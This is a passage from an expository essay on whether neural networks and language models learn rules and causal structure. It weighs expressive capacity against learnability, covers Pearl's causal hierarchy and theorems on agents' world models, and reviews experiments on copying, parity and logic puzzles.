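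The learnability category also combines a claim about data with a claim about training. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that models without any grounding in the world would fail to describe it accurately. Guerzhoy suggests that infinite text might make grounding unnecessary, in which case the problem is a shortage of data. If no amount of text would be enough, the problem is identifiability, and a better training procedure won't solve it. Pearl's complaint looks more like an identifiability problem, because someone could watch barometers and storms forever without learning what happens when a person pushes the needle.

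### From existence to gradient descent

The statistician Cosma Shalizi divides the distance between representing a function and learning it more finely in *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), an entry in his online Notebooks. Slightly simplified, the list has eight steps:

1. Some function in the space, meaning some setting of the network's weights, is exactly the true function.
2. Some function in the space comes as close to the true function as anyone wants.
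3. The true function is the only one in the space with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution that the examples come from.
4. If no function in the space reaches the lowest possible loss, any sequence of functions whose loss approaches it also approaches the true function.
5. The functions that minimise the average loss on a finite sample converge on the true function as the sample grows.
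6. Some algorithm delivers estimates that converge on it.
7. Some tractable algorithm does.
8. Gradient descent does.

Universal approximation is step 2. The steps don't form a strict sequence, because steps 1 and 3 apply when the network can match the function exactly, and steps 2 and 4 apply when it can only approximate it.

The even-number example fails at step 3. If every input is even, "copy the input" and "copy if even, otherwise subtract one" both have an expected loss of zero, so the true function isn't the only minimiser. No algorithm later in the list can fix this, because zero is already the lowest possible loss.

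Step 5 still assumes that whoever trains the network can find the minimum. Even if some weights minimise the loss, there may be no practical procedure for finding them, and if there is one, it may not be gradient descent.

Even step 8 only describes what happens as the data grow without limit. A deployed model comes from one training run on one finite body of text, so the argument still needs a ninth step, which is that this network now computes the function. For a language model, that function is the probability of each next token, so if the text contains wrong sums, it assigns them some probability too.

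### Lookup tables and untrained networks

The inference from "can represent" to "has learned" has two simple counterexamples.

An architecture that can represent any function can also represent a lookup table with a fixed answer for each training input, or a shortcut such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun. Greater capacity allows larger tables. The ten-unit step network that illustrates how networks can approximate x² is itself a lookup table. It stores one answer for each tenth of the interval and returns that answer without squaring the input.

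Expressive capacity covers every setting of the weights, so an architecture has the same capacity before training as after it. Capacity alone therefore can't show that a model has learned more than correlations, because a network with random weights has the same capacity and hasn't learned even the correlations. For example, Lewandowski and colleagues got universal computation out of frozen random networks with the help of trained translators.

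The untrained network is the simpler counterexample because it requires no assumption about what training tends to produce. The lookup table matters more in practice. An untrained network produces gibberish, but a table can be right about every example in its training data, so a user might not notice for some time that it has learned nothing else.

Researchers can test whether a network has only stored a table of answers by holding some cases back. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, describes a small network that turned active sentences into passive ones, such as "John loves Michael" into "Michael is loved by John". With five words for each of the three positions, 125 active sentences were possible. Chalmers trained the network on 75 and tested it on the other 50, and it got all 50 right. If it had trained on all 125, Chalmers notes, a critic could have said that it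 had memorised each one separately. A table of the 75 training sentences would have no entry for the other 50. If the table returned the answer stored for the most similar sentence, at least one word would be wrong every time.

The sentences were not entirely new to the system, however. The network worked on codes of 13 numbers, one for each sentence, and the separate network that produced these codes had trained on all 125 active sentences and their passives. Every word had also almost certainly appeared in every position among the 75 randomly chosen sentences. The result rules out a table of whole sentences, but not something like three small tables, one for each position, with five entries each. Having such tables would be fairly close to knowing how to form the passive in this tiny language.

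### How far capacity should change anyone's mind

None of this makes capacity irrelevant. Imagine someone who is undecided about a particular model and spreads their belief over three hypotheses:

- The architecture cannot represent the rule in question: 0.4.
- It can, but the model has learned only associative structure: 0.3.
- The model has learned functional structure: 0.3.

Now they read a convincing proof that the architecture can represent the rule. The probability of incapacity drops to zero. The other two hypotheses keep their old proportions, so functional structure and associative structure each rise from 0.3 to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Functional structure is now more probable than before, but the ratio between the two is still 1:1.

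A more sceptical reader might start with 0.4 for no capacity, 0.55 for associative and 0.05 for functional. The same proof raises the last two to about 0.92 and 0.08. Readers who never doubted the capacity learn nothing from the proof, and by now these probably include most of the critics who know the mathematics.

The calculation assumes that the proof is equally likely to exist whichever kind of structure the model has. This is reasonable when a mathematician chooses the weights by hand. But if a researcher shows the capacity by training a network until it follows the rule on new inputs, the result is also evidence about training and should shift the ratio.

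Capacity is also a good answer to one objection to a model's success. Suppose a model adds long numbers correctly, and a critic says that it must have memorised the sums because networks of this kind cannot compute them. The proof shows that they can, so the critic can no longer dismiss the correct sums for that reason. The evidence for functional structure still comes from those sums rather than from the proof.

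### When a missing demonstration counts

A model's capacity to represent a function doesn't show that it has learned the function, so it is right to ask for evidence that it has. The claim that it hasn't learned the function also needs evidence. "This model has learned to add" and "this model has not learned to add" are both claims about the same billions of weights, and either could be wrong. Some people assume a limitation until someone disproves it, but without evidence either way they have no grounds for asserting it.

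Guerzhoy separates definite claims about computability and tractability from hedged ones for a similar reason. A sceptic who says a task is intractable needs a proof, while one who says it may be intractable is offering a conjecture.

In their paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Three plus five equals" and got wrong completions. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone. As Guerzhoy recounts, the success of the larger GPT-3 seems to have falsified this prediction. The test was fair for GPT-2, but it was a mistake to treat one model's failure as a limit on every model trained on text alone.

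A company that wants a model to calculate wages should ask for a demonstration first, because errors are expensive. It can sensibly refuse to rely on the model without claiming to know what the model has learned, but its caution is not evidence about what the model has learned.

The lack of a demonstration is evidence against an ability when someone has looked for one and would probably have found it if the model had the ability. The table continues the example, starting with a probability of 0.5 each for associative and functional structure. The chances of passing are invented for illustration.

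| Test | Chance of passing if functional | Chance of passing if associative | Probability of functional after a pass | Probability of functional after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input, good prompt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| New kinds of input, poor prompt | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Inputs much like the training data | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Failing the good test is strong evidence against functional structure. With a poor prompt, even a model that has the rule usually fails, so a failure lowers the probability of functional structure only from 0.50 to 0.47. Scores on familiar inputs are not evidence either way. If nobody has run a test, the probability stays at 0.50, no matter how much time passes without a demonstration.

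Lewandowski and colleagues therefore have a point when they attribute some reported failures to prompting. But that explanation weakens with each serious attempt to get the model to succeed. If researchers have tried many prompts and let the model write out its steps, and it still fails on inputs that a model with the rule should handle, the claim that nobody has found the right prompt starts to look unfalsifiable.

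Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, looked for a demonstration of the universality that theorists had proved. They generated 116 random Turing machines and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 to run them. The prompt explained a seven-step procedure for carrying out one transition (changing the state, writing a symbol and moving the head) of any machine. The model worked through one transition at a time and explained each step. A program checked the resulting tape, and the run ended at the first error. Gemini did best, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 transitions on.

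Because the machines were random, a model could hardly have remembered the right answers from its training text, so the correct transitions suggest that it was applying the procedure. But the prompt supplied that procedure, so the experiment tested how well models follow a method, not whether they had learned one. Rare errors are enough to produce numbers like these, since a model that gets each transition right 97.7% of the time will complete 60 in a row only about a quarter of the time. The falling accuracy by itself doesn't show whether the models were making occasional errors in a general method or using a method that works only for short runs. It does count against the claim that these four models can reliably act as universal computers under this prompt.

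### Permitting systematic thought and guaranteeing it

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network, and asked for more than a demonstration. They wrote that connectionism treats learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling", a complaint similar to the current one that language models learn only correlations. They preferred the Classical theory, in which thoughts have parts, much as sentences do.

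Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence was that human abilities come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. Anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might well be able to say one but not the other, since it is possible to learn one page without the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that connectionist networks were like the phrase book. In the networks they discussed, each thought had its own node, and a network could have one node without having another. Such a network could infer that John went to the store from a sentence that named him among two or four people who went, but not from one that named him among three.

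Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that networks have the capacity for systematicity, since a connectionist could simply build ones that always have both nodes or neither. They agreed that this was possible but objected that it is "not enough just to stipulate systematicity". They said the connectionist must also explain how nature produces only systematic minds.

Paul Smolensky replied that they had underestimated distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern across many units. In his tensor-product scheme, the pattern for a word depends on its role in the sentence. For example, let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1), and let the roles be (1, 0) for the one who loves and (0, 1) for the one who is loved. Adding the two people gives (1, 1) for both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so it can't distinguish them. Multiplying each number for a person by each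 number for that person's role, then adding the results for the two people, gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for the first sentence and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the second.

Fodor and a new co-author, McLaughlin, rejected this argument in a 1990 reply. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, they argue that the task was to explain how systematic abilities could be necessary, not to show that they are possible in a network. They add that the same architecture would also allow Smolensky to wire a network that can represent "a is related to b" only if it can also represent the last of the Mohicans.

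Chalmers replied that the original argument proves too much, because it would also apply to networks built to imitate a Classical computer, which everyone agreed could be systematic. He also argued that the demand for necessity considers the wrong alternatives. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. The test should be whether the system would still have become systematic if it had developed under other reasonable conditions. A complete theory would therefore identify a property that makes any network that has it systematic, and explain how development leads to that property. Chalmers thought that connectionists had identified the property but had not explained how it develops, and wrote that distributed representation "merely allows" this kind of structure without guaranteeing it.

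The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another common reply, that Classical architectures don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write symbolic rules that recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". With either kind of architecture, something else has to rule out such gaps. The encyclopedia also reports that the philosopher Robert Hadley divided systematicity into grades. The weakest requires a network to handle new combinations of words, and a stronger one requires it to handle a word in a position where it never appeared during training. Chalmers's passive sentences almost certainly test only the weakest grade.

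Fodor and Pylyshyn needed a guarantee because they wanted to explain why all human minds are systematic. We don't need one to decide whether a particular language model is systematic. If the model handles "the girl loves John" as readily as "John loves the girl", across words and positions that its training never combined, it is systematic whether or not its architecture guaranteed that it would be. A guarantee, or at least a high probability, matters again for claims about the next model or about language models in general. Those claims would need Chalmers's missing account of development, applied to gradient descent on text instead of childhood.

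## What theory says can be learned from data

A model's ability to represent any function doesn't show that the data determine the right function or that training will find it. The best-known results on when data fail to determine the answer are about causation.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels:

- **Seeing.** How likely is a storm, given that the barometer reads low? Records of what occurs together are enough to answer this.
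- **Doing.** How likely is a storm if someone pushes the needle down? This is a question about an intervention, written do(X = x).
- **Imagining.** The needle was low yesterday and there was a storm. Would there have been one if someone had held the needle up? Questions like this, about what would have happened on a particular occasion, are counterfactual.

One can answer all three kinds of question with a structural causal model, which has a function for each variable and a probability distribution over the unobserved background variables. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes predicting the effect of setting X to 1 by replacing the function for X with the constant 1 and leaving the other functions unchanged. For a counterfactual, one also keeps the background values from the occasion in question.

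Two models with only two variables can agree at one level and differ at another. In the X→Y model, X is a fair coin, and Y copies X 90% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise. In the Y→X model, Y is the fair coin, and X copies Y 90% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise.

| | X→Y model | Y→X model |
|---|---|---|
| Both are 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both are 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| X is 1 and Y is 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
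| X is 0 and Y is 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Y is 1, given that we see X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y is 1, given that we set X to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

No amount of observation can distinguish the two models, but setting X to 1 fifty times usually will, because Y should be 1 about 45 times in the X→Y model and about 25 times in the Y→X model.

Even experiments can't always determine what would have happened in a particular case under different conditions. Suppose X and Y are each either 0 or 1. In the first case, Y is set by a fair coin flip and doesn't depend on X. In the second, a hidden fair coin flip decides whether Y copies X or takes the opposite value. In both cases, Y is 1 half the time, whatever value an experimenter gives X. But suppose X and Y were both 0 on one occasion. If X had been 1 instead, Y would still have been 0 in the first case, but it would have been 1 in the second, because the hidden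 coin must have made Y copy X on that occasion.

### A capacity theorem that doesn't help

Xia and colleagues discuss a causal version of the argument from capacity. Since neural networks can approximate any function, a collection of them might seem able to learn any structural causal model from data that the model generated. To test this, the researchers define a neural causal model, a structural causal model whose functions are all feedforward networks and whose background variables are random numbers between 0 and 1.

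Their first theorem is about as strong as a capacity result can be. For every structural causal model with no causal loops and finitely many possible values for each variable, some neural causal model matches it exactly at all three levels.

They also prove that matching the observational level almost never fixes the levels above it. For almost every true model, there is a neural causal model that reproduces the observational data perfectly and gets interventions wrong. ("Almost" has a technical meaning here. The exceptions make up a vanishing share of all models, much as the number 0.5 makes up a vanishing share of the numbers between 0 and 1.)

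A network trained on pairs from the coin example might happen to implement the true model, but its fit to the data is no evidence that it does, because a network that implements the model with the causal arrow reversed would fit equally well.

Added assumptions can make the inference possible again. They usually come as a causal diagram, which shows what affects what and where hidden common causes might be. In the coin example, if the diagram has an arrow from X to Y and rules out hidden common causes, the probability that Y is 1 when X is set to 1 is 0.9. If the diagram allows a hidden common cause, that probability could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. X would have been 1 anyway on half of all occasions, and these include the 45% on which both variables are 1, so the probability is at least 0.45. On the other half, nobody has observed what Y would be if X were 1, so those occasions could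 add anything from 0 to 0.5.

Xia and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They train two neural causal models that both respect the diagram and fit the data, but push one towards the highest possible answer and the other towards the lowest. If the two answers agree, the data and the diagram determine the effect. In the coin example with a hidden cause, the models would give 0.95 and 0.45, so the effect is not determined. Xia and colleagues prove that the procedure is always correct given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, but it does not supply the diagram, which has to come from another source.

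### Text is not a table of observations

Pearl has used the hierarchy to criticise machine learning in general. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a passage in which he argues that a system that optimises some property of observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays at the level of association whatever its objective is. If that covers language models, no amount of text will teach them what happens when someone intervenes, for example by pushing the needle.

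But the theorem is about data collected without anyone interfering, and text includes reports of people interfering. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper, and the same is true for a language model. Its training text contains experiments, debugging sessions and explanations of why things went wrong.

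In the coin example, suppose each record also notes whether X took its value naturally or someone set it. Among records marked "someone set X to 1", Y is 1 in 90% of cases if the X→Y model is true and in 50% if the Y→X model is. A learner that only predicts the next word of these records has to learn this difference, because it affects the next word. This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the data now include interventions. However, the learner can only learn about interventions that somebody has reported, or ones similar enough for it to generalise to, and some of the reports will be wrong.

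Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a passive learner could pick up a method for finding causes and apply it to causal links it had not seen. They trained a network to imitate an expert in an environment with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed between episodes. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to make a target variable as large as possible. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test episodes the strongest influence on E ran through D.

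The network did its own experiments in the test episodes and got close to the best possible reward. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, where only the five marked ones mattered, it also experimented correctly on combinations of variables that it had never seen anyone experiment on.

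These results don't contradict Pearl, because the network got its causal information by intervening during the test. It learned the strategy passively, and that strategy is more than a store of known links, since no training episode contained the link from D to E.

The researchers then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. It had to work out whether colour, shape or texture mattered in a game by changing objects and learning whether this earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked games, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could then identify the third feature when it mattered, but only if the worked games came with explanations and reasoning. The environments were small and the prompts carefully chosen, and Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning.

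Current language models also learn by acting. In reinforcement learning, for instance, developers let a model write and run programs and reward it when the programs work. A model that changes one line and sees a test fail has carried out an intervention. This teaches it about programs, but for much of the rest of the world it still depends on what people have written down.

### "Causal parrots"

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same observation about text and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes two ways to learn that altitude affects temperature. One is to collect measurements from many places and infer the direction of the effect, which is possible under certain assumptions about the form of the relationship and its random noise. The other is to read it in Wikipedia. On the paper's account, arguably only the first is what we mean by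 understanding.

Zečević and colleagues describe the second route with what they call a meta model, a structural causal model whose variables are facts about causes in another model. Their example uses a real correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth might explain. A variable in the meta model could have the whole diagram "wealth affects both" as its value. Someone who only observes that variable learns that handing out chocolate won't produce laureates. The observational level of the meta model therefore contains answers about interventions in the original model, which they call a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem.

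They conjecture that this explains all of a language model's successes with causal questions, and that a model answers correctly only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training loss. They didn't prove this. A proof would have to identify the source of the causal facts in the training text and show that repeating those facts was the best way to reduce the loss. They consider both steps infeasible or at least extremely difficult, so they only tested how well models answer causal questions. They mostly used models from the GPT-3 era, and the results were uneven.

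One of their own tests fits the conjecture poorly. They asked about causal chains between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 got all six of these questions right. Because the things were invented, GPT-4 couldn't have recalled the answers from its training data. It only had to combine links that the questions supplied, but that takes more than reciting a fact. The general pattern "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" was surely in the training data, but a learner that applies this pattern to things it has never heard of has learned a rule, which is what critics say language models can't do.

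Zečević and colleagues also define "causal" more broadly than their paper's title suggests. They call a model causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from. By that standard, a model that only repeats what it has read is causal about many questions. Their remaining objection is to how the model learned the answers, but most people also learned second-hand that smoking causes cancer.

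### What capable agents must have learned

Other theorems start from what a system can do and derive what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes decisions in an environment changed by interventions. They measure the agent's regret, the gap between how well it does and how well it could have done. They prove that if regret stays low under a large enough range of interventions, an approximate causal model of the environment can be recovered from the agent's decisions. The approximation becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

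The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified version with the coins, the agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1. Before each bet, someone sets X to 1 with probability m and otherwise sets Y to 0, and the agent knows m. If the X→Y model is true, Y is 1 with probability 0.9m, so a good agent bets on 1 whenever m is above 5/9. If the Y→X model is true, Y is 1 with probability only 0.5m, so betting on 1 is never the better choice. An observer can tell which model the agent's bets reflect by gradually raising m and watching whether the agent switches to betting on 1, without asking it about causes.

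Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about agents that pursue new goals in an unchanging environment. Here a world model is a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to in each situation. Suppose an agent can handle any goal made up of at most n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its choices determine each probability P to within

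√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n is 51 and about 0.011 when n is 5,001. An agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action does not have to encode any of these probabilities, even if it always acts optimally.

The probabilities can again be extracted by offering the agent choices. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the agent might have to commit to one of two outcomes, either that at most k of its next ten attempts at something will succeed or that more than k will. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, a competent agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. The value of k at which the agent switches shows roughly what chance of success it is acting on.

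The original theorem requires an agent that never does badly on any goal, never chooses at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Later work relaxes all three requirements. Nayebi assumes only low average regret, allows random choices, and shows that an agent with a partial view must keep a memory that separates histories with different futures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in similar directions. But it notes that if every state looks the same to the agent, its best choices may not depend on the true probabilities, in which case nobody could recover those probabilities from its behaviour.

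Nayebi further assumes that choosing an action amounts to an intervention, and shows that the agent must then approximate the effects of its own actions, which belong to the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. This generally does not guarantee knowledge of counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues point out that it also does not guarantee knowledge of the direction of causation between two things that change at the same moment, because an agent can plan perfectly well without knowing it. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with interventions on its environment than to pursue new goals within it.

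For the dispute about language models, these theorems are more useful than capacity proofs because they show what we could conclude from a model's performance. If a model acting as an agent did well under enough interventions, a critic could no longer say that it had learned only correlations and no causal relations. Someone would first have to demonstrate that performance over a wide range of interventions, since Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes interventions on every variable in the environment. They also stress that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't make it possible to learn one when the training data fit more than one such model.

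The theorems also don't show how the agent works. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices encode the world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and every situation would also meet the theorems' conditions.

### When the data do settle the answer

Enough varied examples can identify many of the rules that critics have in mind, such as addition, because only one function fits them all. The number of examples needed depends on which other functions the learner could learn.

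In the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) explains that universality rules out a guarantee called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. PAC learning requires a number of examples that is enough whichever function in the class is the true one and wherever the inputs come from. No number is enough for a universal class of networks, because such a class can give any finite set of inputs any yes-or-no labels.

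There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. Suppose that each string is labelled "yes" or "no", that any labelling is possible, and that a learner has seen the correct labels for half of the strings. For each remaining string, half of the labellings that fit the data give "yes" and half give "no". Averaged over all these labellings, every learner gets half of the unseen strings wrong. The same argument works for any number of examples if the strings are long enough.

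So the ability to represent any function, which the argument from capacity relies on, also rules out learning every function from a fixed amount of data. Learning is still possible if the learner prefers some functions to others. It might try simple functions first and move to more complex ones only if none of them fit. The number of examples it needs then depends on how complex the true function is. Sutherland adds that large enough decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions) are just as universal as neural networks, though people less often say that decision trees can do anything. If neural networks learn better than decision trees, the reason must therefore be something other than capacity.

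In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma (2022) try to combine capacity and sample size in one definition. Under this definition, some network must compute the target function, and there must be a training loss for which the network with the lowest loss on n random examples is almost always close to the target. This excludes constructions that encode information in weights of unlimited precision.

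They prove that transformers meet this standard for Turing machines that halt within T steps, as long as the transformer can also run for T steps. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the machine's number of states, its number of symbols and the logarithm of T. Raising T from a thousand to a million only doubles its logarithm. The examples need to include only the machine's final yes-or-no answer, not its intermediate steps.

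Most of the proof constructs networks that tolerate small changes to their weights, because such networks need fewer examples. Take a network that multiplies its input by 100 weights in a row, each equal to 1, and outputs "yes" if the result is above 0.5. For an input of 1, the result is 1. If every weight falls by 3%, the result drops to about 0.05 and the output is no longer "yes". Wei and colleagues insert layers that round each intermediate result to 0 or 1 when it is close enough. Every weight can then fall by almost a third without changing the output.

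*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the number of examples a transformer needs to learn a program in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs researchers can translate into transformers. These programs count symbols and compare the counts. To check whether brackets balance, for example, a program can count the opening and closing brackets, make sure the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones, and check that the totals match at the end. For a given program, the bound grows in proportion to the transformer's width and number of layers. A cruder argument would give a bound that grows with the square of the width.

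However, their learner searches by guessing rather than by gradient descent. It picks all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits every example, and starts again if it doesn't. Suppose that running the program requires particular values for 10,000 of the weights, and that each weight can take 256 values. By their formula, about 1.1 million examples, a practical number, are enough to bring the error below 5%. But the learner might need around 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ guesses, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Wei and colleagues also don't explain how to find the right network. Their theorem assumes that someone has found the one with the lowest loss, and they describe that loss as computationally intractable to minimise.

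### Why parity is hard for gradient descent

Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, shows how wide this gap can be. A Turing machine needs only a few states to compute it, so by Wei and colleagues' theorem a modest number of examples is enough to learn it. A fast algorithm can even learn a harder version in which only some positions count and the learner isn't told which. Each example gives one linear equation, and with slightly more random examples than positions, the learner can usually solve the equations to find which positions count.

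Gradient descent has to improve a network step by step, and parity gives it very little information about which changes help. Suppose that the answer depends on 20 positions and that a network has found 19 of them. On random strings it will be right exactly half the time, no better than guessing, because the missing position holds a 1 half the time and each 1 there reverses the answer.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) analyses a further difficulty for transformers, using a measure called average sensitivity. A string's sensitivity is the number of positions where changing a single bit would change the answer, and average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length. For parity, changing any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity for strings of length n is n. For majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are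 1, changing one bit can change the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal, and the average is roughly 0.8√n.

| Length of string | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 101 | about 8 |

When attention averages evenly over 101 positions, flipping one bit changes the average by about 1%. That is fine for majority, because one bit rarely changes the answer. For parity, the network has to turn each of those 1% differences into a complete reversal of its output. Some weights can do this, but small errors in them ruin the result. Hahn and Rofin prove that transformers computing very sensitive functions on long inputs have weights at isolated points, around which the loss rises steeply. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such a point or stay there, and tends to end up with a less sensitive function that fits the training data.

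This may explain why Li and Cotterell's transformers failed at parity even on strings too short for rounding to matter, which their rounding argument couldn't explain. It also explains why writing out the steps helps so much, since the sensitivity of each step then doesn't depend on the string's length.

A transformer can represent this simple rule for strings of a given length, and the data determine it, yet training with a single pass over the data tends to miss it. For this class of functions, a theorem supports critics who claim that gradient descent prefers shallower solutions. The theorem doesn't extend to rules in general, because majority and copying are also rules and are far less sensitive.

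### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) go much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they offer a proof that no feasible procedure can learn human-like behaviour from data. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many samples of human behaviour as time allows and needs only to produce a program that does slightly better than chance at behaving as a person might. They argue that a method that always achieved this in a feasible time would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

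Guerzhoy objects that the proof establishes something other than its stated conclusion. Under standard assumptions about complexity, it shows that systems like language models can't learn some functions, even though a computer can efficiently generate examples of them. It doesn't show that human language is one of those functions.

The objection seems right. No learner can learn every labelling of 20-bit strings from half of them, but many learners can easily learn the labelling "begins with a 1". No single function is unlearnable for every possible learner, because a learner could ignore the data and always output that function. To show that human behaviour cannot be learned, one would need to identify something about it that keeps the learners people actually use from learning it, as Hahn and Rofin did for parity and transformers. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour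 resembles the hard cases in their proof, and Guerzhoy notes that cognitive science is usually not developed enough to support formal claims of this kind.

Guerzhoy also questions the complexity assumptions. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that speak. If producing such creatures is computationally intractable, then either an extraordinarily unlikely event occurred or the assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve) is false. Guerzhoy thinks it is clearly more reasonable to doubt the assumption. This argument is weaker than the first, at least against van Rooij and colleagues. Their proof is about learning from samples of behaviour, and evolution didn't produce humans that way. Even if that learning problem is intractable, another process could produce the same result.

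The proof goes from "learners cannot learn every function" to "they cannot learn this one", which is the same kind of mistake as the argument from capacity, but in the opposite direction.

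## Controlled training experiments

The theorems establish what a network could represent and what its data could determine, but apart from special cases like parity, they give little idea of what a trained network will actually learn. Researchers can find out by choosing a task for which suitable weights certainly exist, training a network on examples of it, and testing the network on examples of a different kind. If the network fails, the reason can't be a lack of capacity.

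### Copying a row of digits

Marcus tested the even-number example on a real network with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, which had to copy ten-digit binary numbers. After training on all 1,024 numbers, it copied them correctly, so a network of this size can represent copying. Marcus then trained it on only the even numbers, whose last binary digit is always 0. Given 1111111111, it produced 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers made no difference. When Marcus informally asked people about a five-digit version, they copied all five digits.

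The explanation lies in how training adjusts the weights. The weight on the connection from unit a to output unit j changes by

learning rate × (target for j − output of j) × (output of j) × (1 − output of j) × (activation of a),

where a unit's activation is the number it passes on. The activation of the sending unit is also a factor in the updates for earlier layers. With even numbers the last input unit always has an activation of 0, so the weights on its outgoing connections never move from their random starting values. Meanwhile the target for the last output unit is always 0, so every update pushes that output towards 0. Nothing in the formula refers to the other outputs, so nine units that copy perfectly can't help the tenth.

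Marcus used the term "training space" for the region covered by the feature values seen in training, and argued that networks of this kind cannot extend a universal rule beyond it. He taught a network to copy all the numbers, both even and odd, and then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers only. The network did not reverse odd numbers correctly, even though it had learned to handle a final 1 when copying.

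Examples with even numbers do not determine the answer for an odd number, and Marcus acknowledged that the network's answer was a perfectly reasonable induction. The experiment therefore shows that the network's inductive bias differs from ours, and that this bias can result from the arithmetic of the weight updates, regardless of what the network can represent.

Much of that arithmetic no longer applies. Marcus considered a device that slides one small copying network along the row, a digit at a time, and agreed that it would copy any digit in any position. He set it aside because it carried out a symbolic program, and he was looking for an alternative to such programs. A transformer similarly uses the same weights at every position, so whatever it learns about a 1 in the third place is available in the tenth. A language model's output probabilities also have to add up to 1, so the update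 for one token depends on the scores of all the others. New words are less of a problem because the model reads them as sequences of familiar pieces.

Part of the argument still holds, because a token that never occurs in training has an untrained input representation, and an input longer than any in training contains positions the model has never used.

### Logic puzzles with a known solution

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment in which the data determined the answer. Their puzzles, called SimpleLogic, consist of facts, if-then rules and a question. For example, suppose Alice is smart, anyone smart is evil, and anyone both evil and cautious is sad. The question is whether Alice is sad, and the answer is no, because nothing establishes that she is cautious. Each puzzle uses between 5 and 30 adjectives, whose meanings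 don't matter, and at most four times as many rules. Solving it takes up to six steps of reasoning.

A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It goes through the rules, adds each conclusion whose conditions are already established, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues wrote this procedure by hand into the weights of BERT, a transformer with 12 layers that reads the whole text at once. The first layer parses the puzzle, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. This model solves puzzles of up to ten steps with 100% accuracy and uses only a small proportion of its weights.

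They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples. Over 99.99% of possible puzzles have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so instead of picking puzzles uniformly at random, they used two other sampling methods. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random, then works out what follows. The "answers first" method randomly decides which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules consistent with that choice. Either method can produce every puzzle in the space, so unlimited data from either would determine the answer to every puzzle. Each dataset had 560,000 puzzles, 80,000 for each number of steps from zero to six.

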